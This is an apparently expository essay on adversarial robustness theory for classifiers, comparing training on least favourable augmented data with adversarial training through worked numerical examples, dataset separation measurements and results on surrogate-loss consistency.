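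Premise 3 can fail even when the pair has no ties, as one of Frank's distributions shows. A tenth of all inputs belong to class "minus" and are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The other nine tenths belong to class "plus" and are spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. The attack budget is 1/8. Without an attacker, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but that classifier has a robust error of 20%. Under attack, the best classifier answers plus everywhere, which misclassifies the whole minus class and gives a robust error of 10%.

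The attacker can reach the 10% by moving all minus inputs outwards by 1/8 and spreading the plus inputs that lie between 1/4 and 3/8 from the centre inwards, until they fill the stretch from 1/8 to 3/8. On that stretch the density is now 0.3 for plus and 0.2 for minus, so there are no ties. The best ordinary classifier predicts plus wherever there are data, and its error is 10%.

After these moves, there is no data in the centre, from −1/8 to 1/8, or beyond −1 and 1, so ordinary training on the pair doesn't determine the labels there. The label in the centre doesn't affect the robust error, which is why Frank uses the example. It does affect the ordinary error, which is 10% if the classifier labels the centre plus and 5% if it labels it minus, because half of the minus inputs lie there before the moves. If the classifier assigns minus beyond −1 and 1, the attacker can push the outermost plus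 inputs over the edge. These make up 15% of all inputs, so the robust error rises from 10% to 25%, while the error on the moved data stays at its minimum of 10%.

In the non-adversarial theory, two classifiers count as the same if they agree on all inputs that can occur, because their errors are then equal. As Frank points out, two such classifiers can have different robust errors, because an attacker can use inputs that never occur naturally. The moved data cover some of those inputs, but an image classifier has to label points in a space of 150,000 dimensions, and any dataset leaves almost all of that space uncovered.

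### More than two classes

With three or more classes, even the reply from equilibrium needs a qualification. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest possible robust error for any finite dataset with any number of classes. They link every group of examples from different classes that the attacker can move to a common point, then solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in which the probabilities of classifying the linked examples correctly sum to at most 1. The solution also gives a best attack. Their classifiers may be randomised, so the same input may, for example, receive label A or label B with probability 1/2 each.

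One of their small examples shows why randomisation is needed. It has one input from each of three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and ε is 1. An attacker can move any two of the inputs to the midpoint of the side between them, but can't move all three to the same point, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.15 from each corner. A classifier that gives one fixed label at each point can be right under attack on at most one of the three inputs, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier that picks between the two possible labels at each midpoint with equal probability is right half the time on every input, so its robust error is 1/2.

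Suppose the attacker builds augmented data by sending half of each input's weight to each of its two midpoints. Every midpoint then holds equal weights from two classes, so the lowest ordinary error is 1/2. A classifier with fixed labels reaches this error by assigning each midpoint either of its two classes, but every such classifier has a robust error of at least 2/3. For two classes, training on the pair might by luck select a classifier whose robust error equals its error on the moved data. In this example, there is no such classifier with fixed labels to select. Dohmatob's theorem covers only two equally likely classes, and he suggests treating larger problems by setting one class against the others.

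### The least favourable pair as an assumption

Premise 4 is an assumption about what an engineer can compute. The pair depends on the two class distributions, and the engineer has only a sample from each. Dohmatob remarks that the number of examples his matching algorithm needs for an accurate answer typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. He presents this as a problem for the attacker, under the heading "No Free lunch for the attacker", but it is equally a problem for an engineer who wants to use the attack to make training data.

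The 10,000-feature example shows how far an estimate from a sample can be from the true robust Bayes error. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can make the two classes identical, so the robust Bayes error is 50%. A matching algorithm looks for pairs of examples from opposite classes in which no feature differs by more than 0.12. Two random examples from opposite classes are that close on a single feature about 7% of the time, but the probability that they are that close on all 10,000 is less than 1 in 10^11,000. The algorithm would find no such pair in any dataset anyone could collect, so it would report a robust Bayes error of 0 and leave every example unchanged.

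### When the classes are too far apart

The same outcome, with nothing for the attacker to match, is correct when the classes really are more than 2ε apart. D, the share of each class that the attacker cannot pair off, is then 1, and the robust Bayes error is 0. D is also the smallest total variation that the attacker can produce by moving the classes. Since total variation is never greater than 1, every permitted movement of the data gives exactly 1 and counts as least favourable, including leaving all the data in place. Ordinary training on the original dataset would therefore follow the advice to the letter, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one augmentation over another, or to augment at all.

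The datasets researchers usually use to compare defences appear to be of this kind. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four of them: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a selection of classes). They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

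| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few faulty examples, such as identical images with different labels. SVHN had three among its 73,257 training images, too few to affect the robust Bayes error noticeably. The distances in every row exceed 2ε. They are about 1.5 times 2ε for the SVHN training images and about 18 times 2ε for the Restricted ImageNet training images.

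The measurements agree with an earlier calculation in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, which matched 2,000 training images of class 3 with 2,000 of class 7 in each of three datasets. With the same kind of distance, the lowest possible robust error on CIFAR-10 was 0 up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual one. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it was 0 at almost every budget below 0.5, and at 0.5 the attacker could turn any image uniform grey. When the budget instead limited the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels, the calculation gave error rates above 0 at the larger budgets. The formula can therefore be informative about image data, but not in the setting where most comparisons of defences take place.

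Yang and colleagues also trained networks on these datasets. Their results test premise 3 directly because the original data are already a least favourable pair. The attack took ten gradient steps.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training: accuracy without attack | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 43.51% |
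| Restricted ImageNet | 93.47% | 7.89% | 82.25% |
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.20% | 59.83% | 97.21% |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.51% | 86.01% | 98.03% |

For CIFAR-10, the results on the training images rule out a shortage of training examples as the whole explanation for these test accuracies. The ordinary network classified 100% of the unaltered training images correctly, the best possible result on a least favourable pair, but none of them correctly under attack. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of the same images correctly under attack, so its fall to 43.51% on test images is a problem of too little data or too much overfitting. The ordinary network fails as in the six-point example, on a much larger scale, because it labels the training images correctly but mislabels points close to them.

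In the MNIST rows, both networks were trained on the same images in the ordinary way, both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and D is 1 for both. Their accuracies under attack still differ by 26 percentage points, and the only difference is the network. A quantity that depends only on the data and ε therefore can't determine how robust an ordinarily trained model will be.

Yang and colleagues give a robust classifier for separated data. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. An input of class A is at distance 0 from class A and more than 2ε from every other class. If an attacker moves it by ε, the first distance grows to at most ε and the others remain greater than ε, so the label stays the same. On the training images, this is the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses no attacks or augmented data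 and is perfectly robust there at the usual budgets. But the rule requires every member of each class, including images nobody has collected. With only a sample, a new image of a cat may well be closer to a dog in the dataset than to any cat in it.

Yang and colleagues write that the distances between their samples do not prove perfect robustness on the underlying distributions. They argue only that very similar images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The 10,000-feature example suggests more caution, because there every sample would look well separated even though the classes can be made identical. Such a hidden overlap is implausible for most of these images, because photographs are not independent random noise and people can tell the classes apart after the usual attacks. Whether or not the classes overlap, an engineer who applies the formula to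 the dataset at hand will find D = 1 and get no guidance from it.

Separation also does not make robust learning as easy as ordinary learning. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a straight boundary can separate even after the attacker changes the inputs. Under a condition on the shape of the data, the number of examples needed to reach low ordinary error does not depend on the number of features. The paper also proves a lower bound for robust learning on the same kind of data.

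Adversarial training falls well short of the theoretical limit too. Frank cites 71% as the robust accuracy of a leading method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, where the measured separation would allow close to 100%. Dai and colleagues found that the gap between adversarially trained models and the best possible classifier is much larger with many classes than with two. A large gap is a reason to look for better training methods, but it isn't evidence that augmentation is one of them.

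### Two sides of one equality

The minimax equality means that two problems have the same optimal value V. Augmentation with the least favourable pair addresses the problem in which the attacker commits before the engineer, and adversarial training addresses the one in which the engineer commits first.

The two problems have the same value, V, but different kinds of solution. Solving the first gives a pair of distributions, and a classifier fitted to them can have any robust error from V upwards. In the CIFAR-10 example, V is 0 and the network's robust error is 100%. Solving the second gives a classifier whose robust error is V by definition. If both procedures could be carried out perfectly, adversarial training would give the engineer what they want without premise 3, but augmentation would still need that premise.

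The second solution does not give us the first either. In the six-point example, the robustly optimal threshold at 3.25 makes the same two mistakes with and without an attacker, so leaving every point in place is one worst-case attack on it. An engineer who used this threshold as the reference model, attacked it once and stored the result could end up with the original six points. The nearest-input classifier makes no mistakes on those points, but its robust error is 5/6.

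In practice, nobody solves either problem exactly. Adversarial training uses approximate attacks, a surrogate loss and a limited model, and it can stop far from V. Augmentation might come closer in some cases, or almost as close with much less computation. Either could be a reason to prefer augmentation, but neither follows from the equality. Because the equality is symmetrical, it gives no more reason to replace adversarial training with augmentation than to do the reverse.

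## A two-feature example worked in numbers

With two normally distributed features, the best robust classifier has a simple formula, so we can compare the procedures exactly. Suppose the classes +1 and −1 are equally likely. The first feature has a mean of +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of +0.3 and −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The features are independent within each class, and the attacker may move each by up to ε = 0.4.

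Without an attacker, the second feature is more useful. A classifier that uses it alone has an error of 6.7%, compared with 15.9% for the first feature alone. But the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.4, which is more than the second feature's mean, so the attacker can push that feature past zero for a typical input of either class. The attack always leaves at least 0.6 of the first feature's mean.

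### The best rule and the least favourable shift

A linear rule computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive. To lower the score of a class +1 input as far as possible, the attacker moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which takes ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) off the score. The score itself follows a normal distribution, so

robust error = Φ( −[w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|)] / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²) )

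where μᵢ is the mean of feature i in class +1 and σᵢ is its standard deviation. Class −1 gives the same figure by symmetry.

Now let the attacker commit first and shift the two class means towards each other, from μ to μ − z and from −μ to −μ + z. The best classifier for the shifted data weights each feature by its remaining mean divided by its variance:

wᵢ ∝ (μᵢ − zᵢ) / σᵢ²

Its error is Φ(−α), where α² is the sum of (μᵢ − zᵢ)²/σᵢ² over the features. Each term involves only one feature, so the attacker can minimize α by minimizing each term separately. For positive means, the best choice is zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε), the same as for features of unit variance. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) calls subtracting this zᵢ from each μᵢ soft-thresholding.

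The least favourable shift is (0.4, 0.3). It leaves the features with means of 0.6 and 0, so the best rule ignores the second feature and has an error of Φ(−0.6), or 27.4%, on the shifted data. The formula for the robust error also gives 27.4% for this rule on the original data, so by the minimax argument no classifier of any shape has a lower robust error.

The appendix of *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* contains the same solution for independent features. With Dohmatob's limit of ε instead of 2ε, each class moves by only (0.2, 0.2), and the lower bound is 17.3% instead of 27.4%. A classifier trained on data shifted by that amount gives the second feature about three times the weight of the first and has a robust error of 40.4%.

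### Five trainings compared

In the comparison below, the engineer has unlimited data. The four ordinary training runs fit a linear discriminant, whose weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the class mean. Adversarial training minimises the logistic loss.

| Training | Class +1 mean in the training data | Second weight if the first is 1 | Error on its own training data | Error without an attack | Robust error |
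|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered data | (1, 0.3) | 7.5 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary, least favourable data | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 27.4% | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary, stored full-strength attacks | (0.6, −0.1) | −4.2 | 21.7% | 57.6% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary, half unaltered and half attacked | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.2 | 20.7% | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial training | Changes with the model | 0 | 27.4% | 15.9% | 27.4% |

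Ordinary training on unaltered data gives weights of 1 and 7.5. The mean score in class +1 is 3.25, and the attacker can reduce it by 0.4 × 8.5 = 3.4, to −0.15, which is just on the wrong side of zero. The earlier example with 10,000 weak features is a more extreme case. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), the source of that construction, concludes that adversarial training is "necessary" for robustness in such a setting. That is too strong if it means that no ordinary training can work, since in the two-feature example ordinary training reaches the optimum on the least favourable data, and also on the first feature alone with no attack. The same paper finds that ordinary training can produce a robust classifier using only the features that correlate well with the label.

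For some distributions, the best classifier for unaltered data is also the best one under attack, so the engineer needs neither procedure. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) show that, with independent features and equally likely classes, this happens only if all non-zero means have the same size and that size is at least ε. If the second feature in the example had a mean of 1 instead of 0.3, the attacker would shrink both means by the same proportion, and the best weights would keep their ratio. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice.

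### Why the strongest attack makes poor training data

The third row shows fixed augmentation, with the classifier from the first row as the reference model. Both of that classifier's weights are positive, so the attacker moves both features by the full 0.4. The second feature's mean in class +1 falls from 0.3 to −0.1. In the stored data, a low value of this feature is therefore evidence for class +1, and the new model gives the feature a negative weight.

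That evidence is misleading for unaltered inputs, in which the feature still has a mean of +0.3. The new model misclassifies 57.6% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. An attacker who knows the new model moves the second feature's mean the other way, from +0.3 to +0.7, and the robust error reaches 96.2%.

The engineer would see none of this in the training results. The model's error on the stored data is 21.7%, which is lower than the 27.4% on the least favourable data. A shift of 0.4 does the most damage to the reference model, but it goes past the point where the second feature becomes useless, so the feature is informative again.

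A weaker attack on the same reference model would have been better. With a stored budget of 0.3, the attacked means are 0.7 and 0, the second weight is zero, and the resulting classifier is optimal against the real budget of 0.4. Overshooting 0.3 does more harm than undershooting it by the same amount. A stored budget of 0.25 gives a robust error of 34%, while a stored budget of 0.35 gives 76%. In this example, the right augmentation removes the information in the weak feature and goes no further, but nothing in an attack on a single model makes it stop at that point.

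As in the six-point example, attacking the optimal robust classifier instead does not solve the problem. That classifier ignores the second feature, so its gradient with respect to that feature is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves it unchanged. The stored data have means of 0.6 and 0.3, and ordinary training on them gives a robust error of 59.5%, which is higher than the error from training on the unaltered data.

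Training on a mix of attacked and original data is much safer. In a half-and-half mix, the second feature keeps a mean of 0.1 in class +1. Because the attack moves both features together, the mix also adds 0.04 to the variance of each feature and creates a covariance of 0.04 between them. The discriminant gives weights of 1 and 1.2. Its robust error is 32.0%, within five percentage points of the optimum, and its error without an attack is 9.3%. An engineer who also cares about unaltered inputs might well prefer it to the classifier with the lowest robust error, which is wrong on 15.9% of them. The second weight would fall to zero only if attacked examples made up about 69% of the mix. Calculating that share requires the same means and variances as calculating the least favourable shift directly.

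### Why adversarial training reaches the optimum

Adversarial training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score margin after the worst attack:

m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − 0.4(|w₁| + |w₂|)

Set w₂ to 0 and keep any value of w₁. Let S be the average of 1/(1 + e^m), which is always positive. The features are independent within each class, so the effect of a small change in w₂ depends only on S, the second feature's mean and the budget:

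- If w₂ rises from 0, the loss rises at the rate (0.4 − 0.3)S = 0.1S.
- If w₂ falls from 0, the loss rises at the rate (0.4 + 0.3)S = 0.7S.

The loss rises as w₂ moves away from 0 in either direction. Since the loss is convex in the weights, w₂ = 0 is the best choice for every w₁. The problem then reduces to ordinary logistic regression on one feature with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, which gives w₁ = 1.2. These weights give the optimal robust classifier. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) proves a similar lemma for another mixture of normal distributions, in which minimising the loss under attack can give zero weight to every feature except the first.

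Adversarial training works here, even though it uses the same full-strength attacks that ruined the stored dataset, because the attack reverses when w₂ changes sign. While w₂ is slightly positive, the attack puts the second feature's mean at −0.1, and the next step lowers w₂. Once w₂ is slightly negative, the attack moves the mean to 0.7, and the next step raises w₂ by seven times as much as a downward step lowers it. With a small, constant step size, there are therefore about seven steps down for every step up. The average downward shift of the second feature over those eight steps is (7 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4)/8 = 0.3, which is the least favourable shift.

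Fitting a linear discriminant to all the attacks saved from this late stage of training would therefore also give a second weight of zero. A more flexible classifier could still exploit the second feature in the saved data, because its distribution has a different shape in each class even though its mean is zero in both.

Recomputing the attacks is not enough if the model changes too much between them. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study a version of adversarial training that refits the model completely after each new attack. They use a linear classifier with a different surrogate loss, the hinge loss, and do not assume normal distributions. They prove that a non-zero weight on any feature whose mean is smaller than the budget cannot keep its sign from one round to the next. Refitting linear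 discriminants this way in the two-feature example makes the weights alternate forever between (0.6, −2.5) and (0.6, 17.5). The robust error alternates between 96.2% and 65.2%, although the second model makes almost no mistakes on the attacked data it was fitted to.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that their game has an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the classifier gives zero weight to such features. The attack in the equilibrium they construct shifts each weak feature's mean exactly to zero, as in the two-feature example. In a simulation with 2,000 features, they compared complete refitting with direct minimisation of the loss under the worst attack. Refitting gave 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Direct minimisation gave 70% in both cases, the most that the one reliable feature allowed.

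They then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with a budget of 64/255 per pixel. With five gradient steps between attacks, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20%, compared with about 80% for direct minimisation. With a single gradient step between attacks, the two methods did about equally well. A second step lowered robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. This fits the arithmetic of the two-feature example, since stored attacks are the extreme case in which the engineer never updates the attack.

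### Estimating the shift from data

The figures so far assume that the engineer knows the means and variances. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) analyse the case where the engineer has to estimate them from n examples with d features. Their method estimates the class mean and the covariance matrix, computes the least favourable shift for those estimates, and calculates the weights from the shifted mean. Moving every training example by the estimated shift and then fitting a linear discriminant gives the same weights, so the method is equivalent to ordinary training on adversarially augmented data in the sense relevant to Dohmatob's theorem.

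Dan and colleagues prove that its robust error exceeds the optimum by at most an amount of order

r · e^(−r²/8) · d/n

where r is twice α, or 1.2 in the two-feature example. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For normally distributed classes with a common covariance matrix, Dohmatob's advice thus comes with a guarantee.

The guarantee depends heavily on knowing the shape of the distributions. In the 10,000-feature example, where matching individual examples failed, means estimated from 50,000 examples would typically be within about 0.0045 of the true 0.03, so almost certainly all of them would be smaller than the budget of 0.06. Dan and colleagues' method would then correctly conclude that the attacker can make the classes identical. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of photographs.

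Even with normal distributions, the engineer needs the correlations as well as the means to choose the shift. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.5 within each class. The least favourable shift is then (0.4, 0.24), and the lowest robust error is still 27.4%. Now suppose the engineer ignores the correlation and uses (0.4, 0.3) again. The second feature's mean is then zero after the shift, but its noise still carries information about the noise in the first. Ordinary training puts a negative weight on the second feature to cancel some of that noise, and the attacker exploits that weight, which raises the robust error to 90.8%.

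Augmentation with the correct shift succeeds here because the classes overlap. After the shift, both classes have some probability everywhere on the plane, and they are equally likely only along the line x₁ = 0, so the best classifier for the shifted data is unique except on that line, and it is the robust one. With separated image classes, many classifiers fit the training data equally well, and the two-feature example cannot show which of them a neural network would learn from either stored or fresh attacks.

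## What changes for models that are actually trained

The formulas so far count errors and allow every function from inputs to labels as a classifier. A neural network, however, is trained on a surrogate loss, because the error count has zero gradient almost everywhere, and its architecture limits which functions it can represent.

### The minimax theorem for a smooth loss

With two classes, a model usually returns a score f(x) and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−f)) for an input of class A and log(1 + e^f) for one of class B, with natural logarithms. The model's predicted probability of class A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If a share η of the probability at some point belongs to class A, the average loss there is

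−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p)

This is smallest only at p = η. A loss with this property, that only the true probabilities minimise it, is called strictly proper.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, by Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed, proves for such losses what Pydi and Jog proved for the count of errors. The lowest attacked loss any score function can reach equals the highest loss an attacker can force by moving the two classes before the score function is chosen. Every score function that minimises the attacked loss also minimises the ordinary loss on the least favourable data. If the loss is strictly proper, the function's predicted probability therefore equals η almost everywhere those data have mass.

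In the six-point example, class A has inputs at 0, 2 and 6, class B has inputs at 1, 4.5 and 9, and ε is 1. To maximize the number of errors, the attacker could move 2 and 1 together and leave 0 alone, which created a harmful tie. To maximize the logistic loss, the attacker does better by moving both 0 and 2 to 1, where class B already has an input. The best prediction there is a probability of 2/3 for A, and the three inputs have a total loss of 1.91, compared with 1.39 for the earlier move. The inputs at 6 and 4.5 still meet at 5.25, where the best prediction is 1/2. The average loss over all six inputs is 0.549. A model that predicts a probability for A of 2/3 from −1 to 3, 1/2 from 3.5 to 7, and nearly zero from 8 to 10 has the same average loss under attack, so both the model and the moved data are optimal.

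The smooth loss removes the harmful tie, but ordinary training on the moved data still determines the predictions only at 1, 5.25 and 9. A model that predicts A only in a narrow strip around 1, and B on either side of it, can have the lowest possible loss on that data and still fail when the inputs at 0, 1 and 2 are attacked.

Adversarial training constrains the model's predictions at more points, because its loss depends on the predictions everywhere within ε of an original input. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* that its solution may still not be unique, since the loss doesn't depend on predictions farther away. The attacker can't reach those points either, so predictions there don't affect the robust error.

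### When a low attacked loss means a low robust error

If an attacker can get an input misclassified, then at some point within reach the model gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2. The worst loss on that input is then at least log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over the data, this gives

robust error ≤ attacked loss / 0.693

An attacked loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a robust error of at most 1.4% on the same data. The inequality holds for any model and any number of classes, as long as the engineer computes the attacked loss with the true worst-case attack. Weaker attacks underestimate the loss, so the guarantee no longer holds.

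This inequality is most useful when the classes are more than 2ε apart, because a flexible enough model can then reduce the attacked loss to zero. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove a general version for two classes. If the robust Bayes error is 0, every surrogate loss of the usual form that works without an attacker also works with one. The common image datasets appear to be separated in this way, and for them the transport formula gave no guidance on augmentation. Ordinary training on stored data has a matching inequality, but it bounds only the error on the stored data. So for separated classes the theory favours adversarial training, at least if the attacks are strong enough and the model can fit them.

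If the classes overlap under attack, the attacked loss cannot reach zero and the inequality becomes loose. In the six-point example, the inequality gives a bound of 79%, while the lowest robust error is 33%. A better test is whether the robust error of a sequence of models must approach its minimum whenever their attacked loss does. A loss that passes this test is called adversarially consistent.

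The logistic loss fails the test on the six points. The optimal score around 4.5 and 6 is exactly 0, because the attacker can make the two inputs indistinguishable. Suppose training ends with a score of +0.01 from 3.5 to 5.5 and −0.01 from 5.5 to 7. The average attacked loss is then less than 0.002 above its minimum. But the model predicts A around the class B input at 4.5, and the attacker can push the class A input at 6 to where the model predicts B. The model therefore misclassifies both inputs under attack, and the robust error is 1/2 instead of 1/3, however close the two scores come to 0.

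*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* describes a more extreme case. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and the model's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. An attacker can move any input either to the centre or to a point beside it, so the robust error is 100%. A model that always gives the same answer would be wrong only half the time. Yet as n grows, the first model's loss under attack approaches its minimum.

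Meunier and colleagues proved that every convex loss fails for some distribution. Where the classes are equally likely, a convex loss φ satisfies

½φ(f) + ½φ(−f) ≥ φ(0)

so a score of 0 is optimal, and the slightest change to it can flip the label. According to *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, a loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when some score, or a sequence of scores, brings the left-hand side below φ(0). One such loss is the shifted sigmoid, φ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(f−τ)) with τ > 0. For τ = 1, φ(0) is 0.73, but a large score of either sign has an average loss close to 0.5, so training pushes the model to commit to one class.

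Meunier and colleagues had proposed losses of this kind but could not prove them consistent. They showed only that a low attacked loss leads to a low error on the data of an optimal attack, "in a game where the attacker plays before the classifier". The same gap undermines training on the least favourable pair. Consistency requires a loss that is not convex, and the shifted sigmoid is almost flat for badly misclassified inputs, which makes it harder to minimise.

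Convex losses can still be consistent for a particular distribution. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that, for classes with densities, they are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, meaning that some least favourable pair has no ties. This condition holds for bell curves with means of +1 and −1 and equal spread when ε is below 1, and for two bell curves with the same mean and different spreads at every ε. But Frank cites a distribution where it fails for every positive ε, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. Ties can therefore be a problem for adversarial training with the logistic loss as well as for training on the least favourable pair.

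The distance from a tie also affects how tightly a model's excess loss bounds its excess error. Without an attacker, if the less likely class has a share of at most 1/3 at every point, a model's excess error is at most about 18 times its excess logistic loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* extends this kind of bound to losses under attack, with the shares measured on the least favourable data.

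### Models that cannot represent every classifier

These results allow every score function. For restricted models, *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argues against convex losses with linear classifiers, except under a low-noise condition. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) reaches similar negative results for other types of model, including one built from ReLU units, which are standard in neural networks. Meunier and colleagues object that both papers count a score of 0 as a mistake for both classes. At a single point where the two classes are equally likely, a convex loss leads to a score of 0, which that definition treats as 100% error even without an attacker. This objection weakens the two papers' evidence, but Meunier and colleagues also reach a negative result for convex losses using the usual definition.

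A restricted choice of models can also break the minimax equality. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with two equally likely classes on a line. All inputs of the minus class are at 0, half of the plus class is at −1 and half at +1, and ε is 1. The engineer may choose only between two classifiers:

- The first answers plus below −1/2 and minus elsewhere.
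- The second answers plus above +1/2 and minus elsewhere.

Each of the two classifiers has an error of 25% without an attacker and 100% with one. Against the first, for example, the attacker moves the minus inputs to −1 and the plus inputs to 0. If the engineer picks one of the two classifiers at random for every input, the attacker has to guess which side to move a minus input to and is right half the time. This lowers the robust error to 75%.

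If the attacker moves first, its best move is to send half of the minus inputs to each side and all the plus inputs to 0. Either classifier has an error of 3/4 on these data, so ordinary training on them would produce one of the two, with a robust error of 100%. Adversarial training that switches to the better classifier after each attack would alternate between them forever. Neither procedure finds the optimum because the optimum is a mixture of the two classifiers. Randomising is needed only because the choice is restricted to these two, since a classifier that always predicts minus would have a robust error of only 1/2.

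Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the equality holds again for any set of models if the engineer may randomise over them. They also show that randomising is unnecessary if the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is also convex. This covers linear models with the logistic loss, such as the one in the two-feature example, but not neural networks. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than with a single adversarially trained network, but training two networks this way took about four times as long.

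### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a split prediction can be necessary even if every classifier is allowed. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, consider three equally likely classes with one input each, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in coordinates, and ε is 1, so the attacker can move all three inputs to (0, 0). A classifier's probabilities for the three classes there add up to 1, so it is right a third of the time on average, and its robust error is at least 2/3.

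Kim and Kwon reach a robust error of 2/3 with a classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/3 at (0, 0). At points that only two of the inputs can reach, it gives each of their classes 1/2. A classifier that answers class 1 everywhere within reach of (0, 1) also has a robust error of 2/3, because it is always right on that input and fails on the other two. Their claim that any robust classifier must split its prediction equally at (0, 0) is therefore wrong for the count of errors.

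The equal split is necessary with cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the logistic loss, because the average loss at (0, 0) is at least log 3 and only equal probabilities reach that value. García Trillos and García Trillos prove a duality theorem that covers cross-entropy and other convex losses for any number of classes.

For the count of errors, a split becomes necessary when inputs conflict in pairs without all meeting at one point, as in the earlier equilateral triangle. That triangle used Euclidean distance. If the budget limits each pixel separately, as it usually does for images, the points within reach of an input form a box, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. Three inputs can then never force a split, but five can:

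| Input | Class | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) and (−1, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) and (3, 2) |
| (3, 2) | 1 | (2, 0) and (1, 3) |
| (1, 3) | 2 | (3, 2) and (−1, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | (1, 3) and (0, 0) |

Each coordinate may change by up to 1, and the five conflicting pairs form a ring. Any three of the five inputs include a conflicting pair, so a classifier with fixed labels can be right under attack on at most two, and its robust error is at least 3/5. A classifier that gives each of the two classes probability 1/2 wherever two boxes overlap has a robust error of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

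Kim and Kwon show with their own example that the lowest robust error can jump. Moving the third input from (−1, 0) to (−1.001, 0) puts it out of reach of the other two and lowers that error from 2/3 to 1/3. To get guarantees for models fitted to a sample, they replace the hard budget with a smooth penalty on distance. With d ≥ 3 features, the excess loss of the best robust classifier for n examples then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image and 50,000 training images, that factor is 0.996, so the guarantee is almost useless in practice unless the images effectively occupy far fewer dimensions.

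### Adversarial training as ordinary steps on fresh data

For one example, adversarial training lowers the worst loss

g(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the alteration. It might seem that the gradient of g has to account for how the worst alteration changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that it does not. If L is smooth in θ and a single alteration δ* is the worst, then

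∇g(θ) = ∇L(θ, δ*), with δ* held fixed

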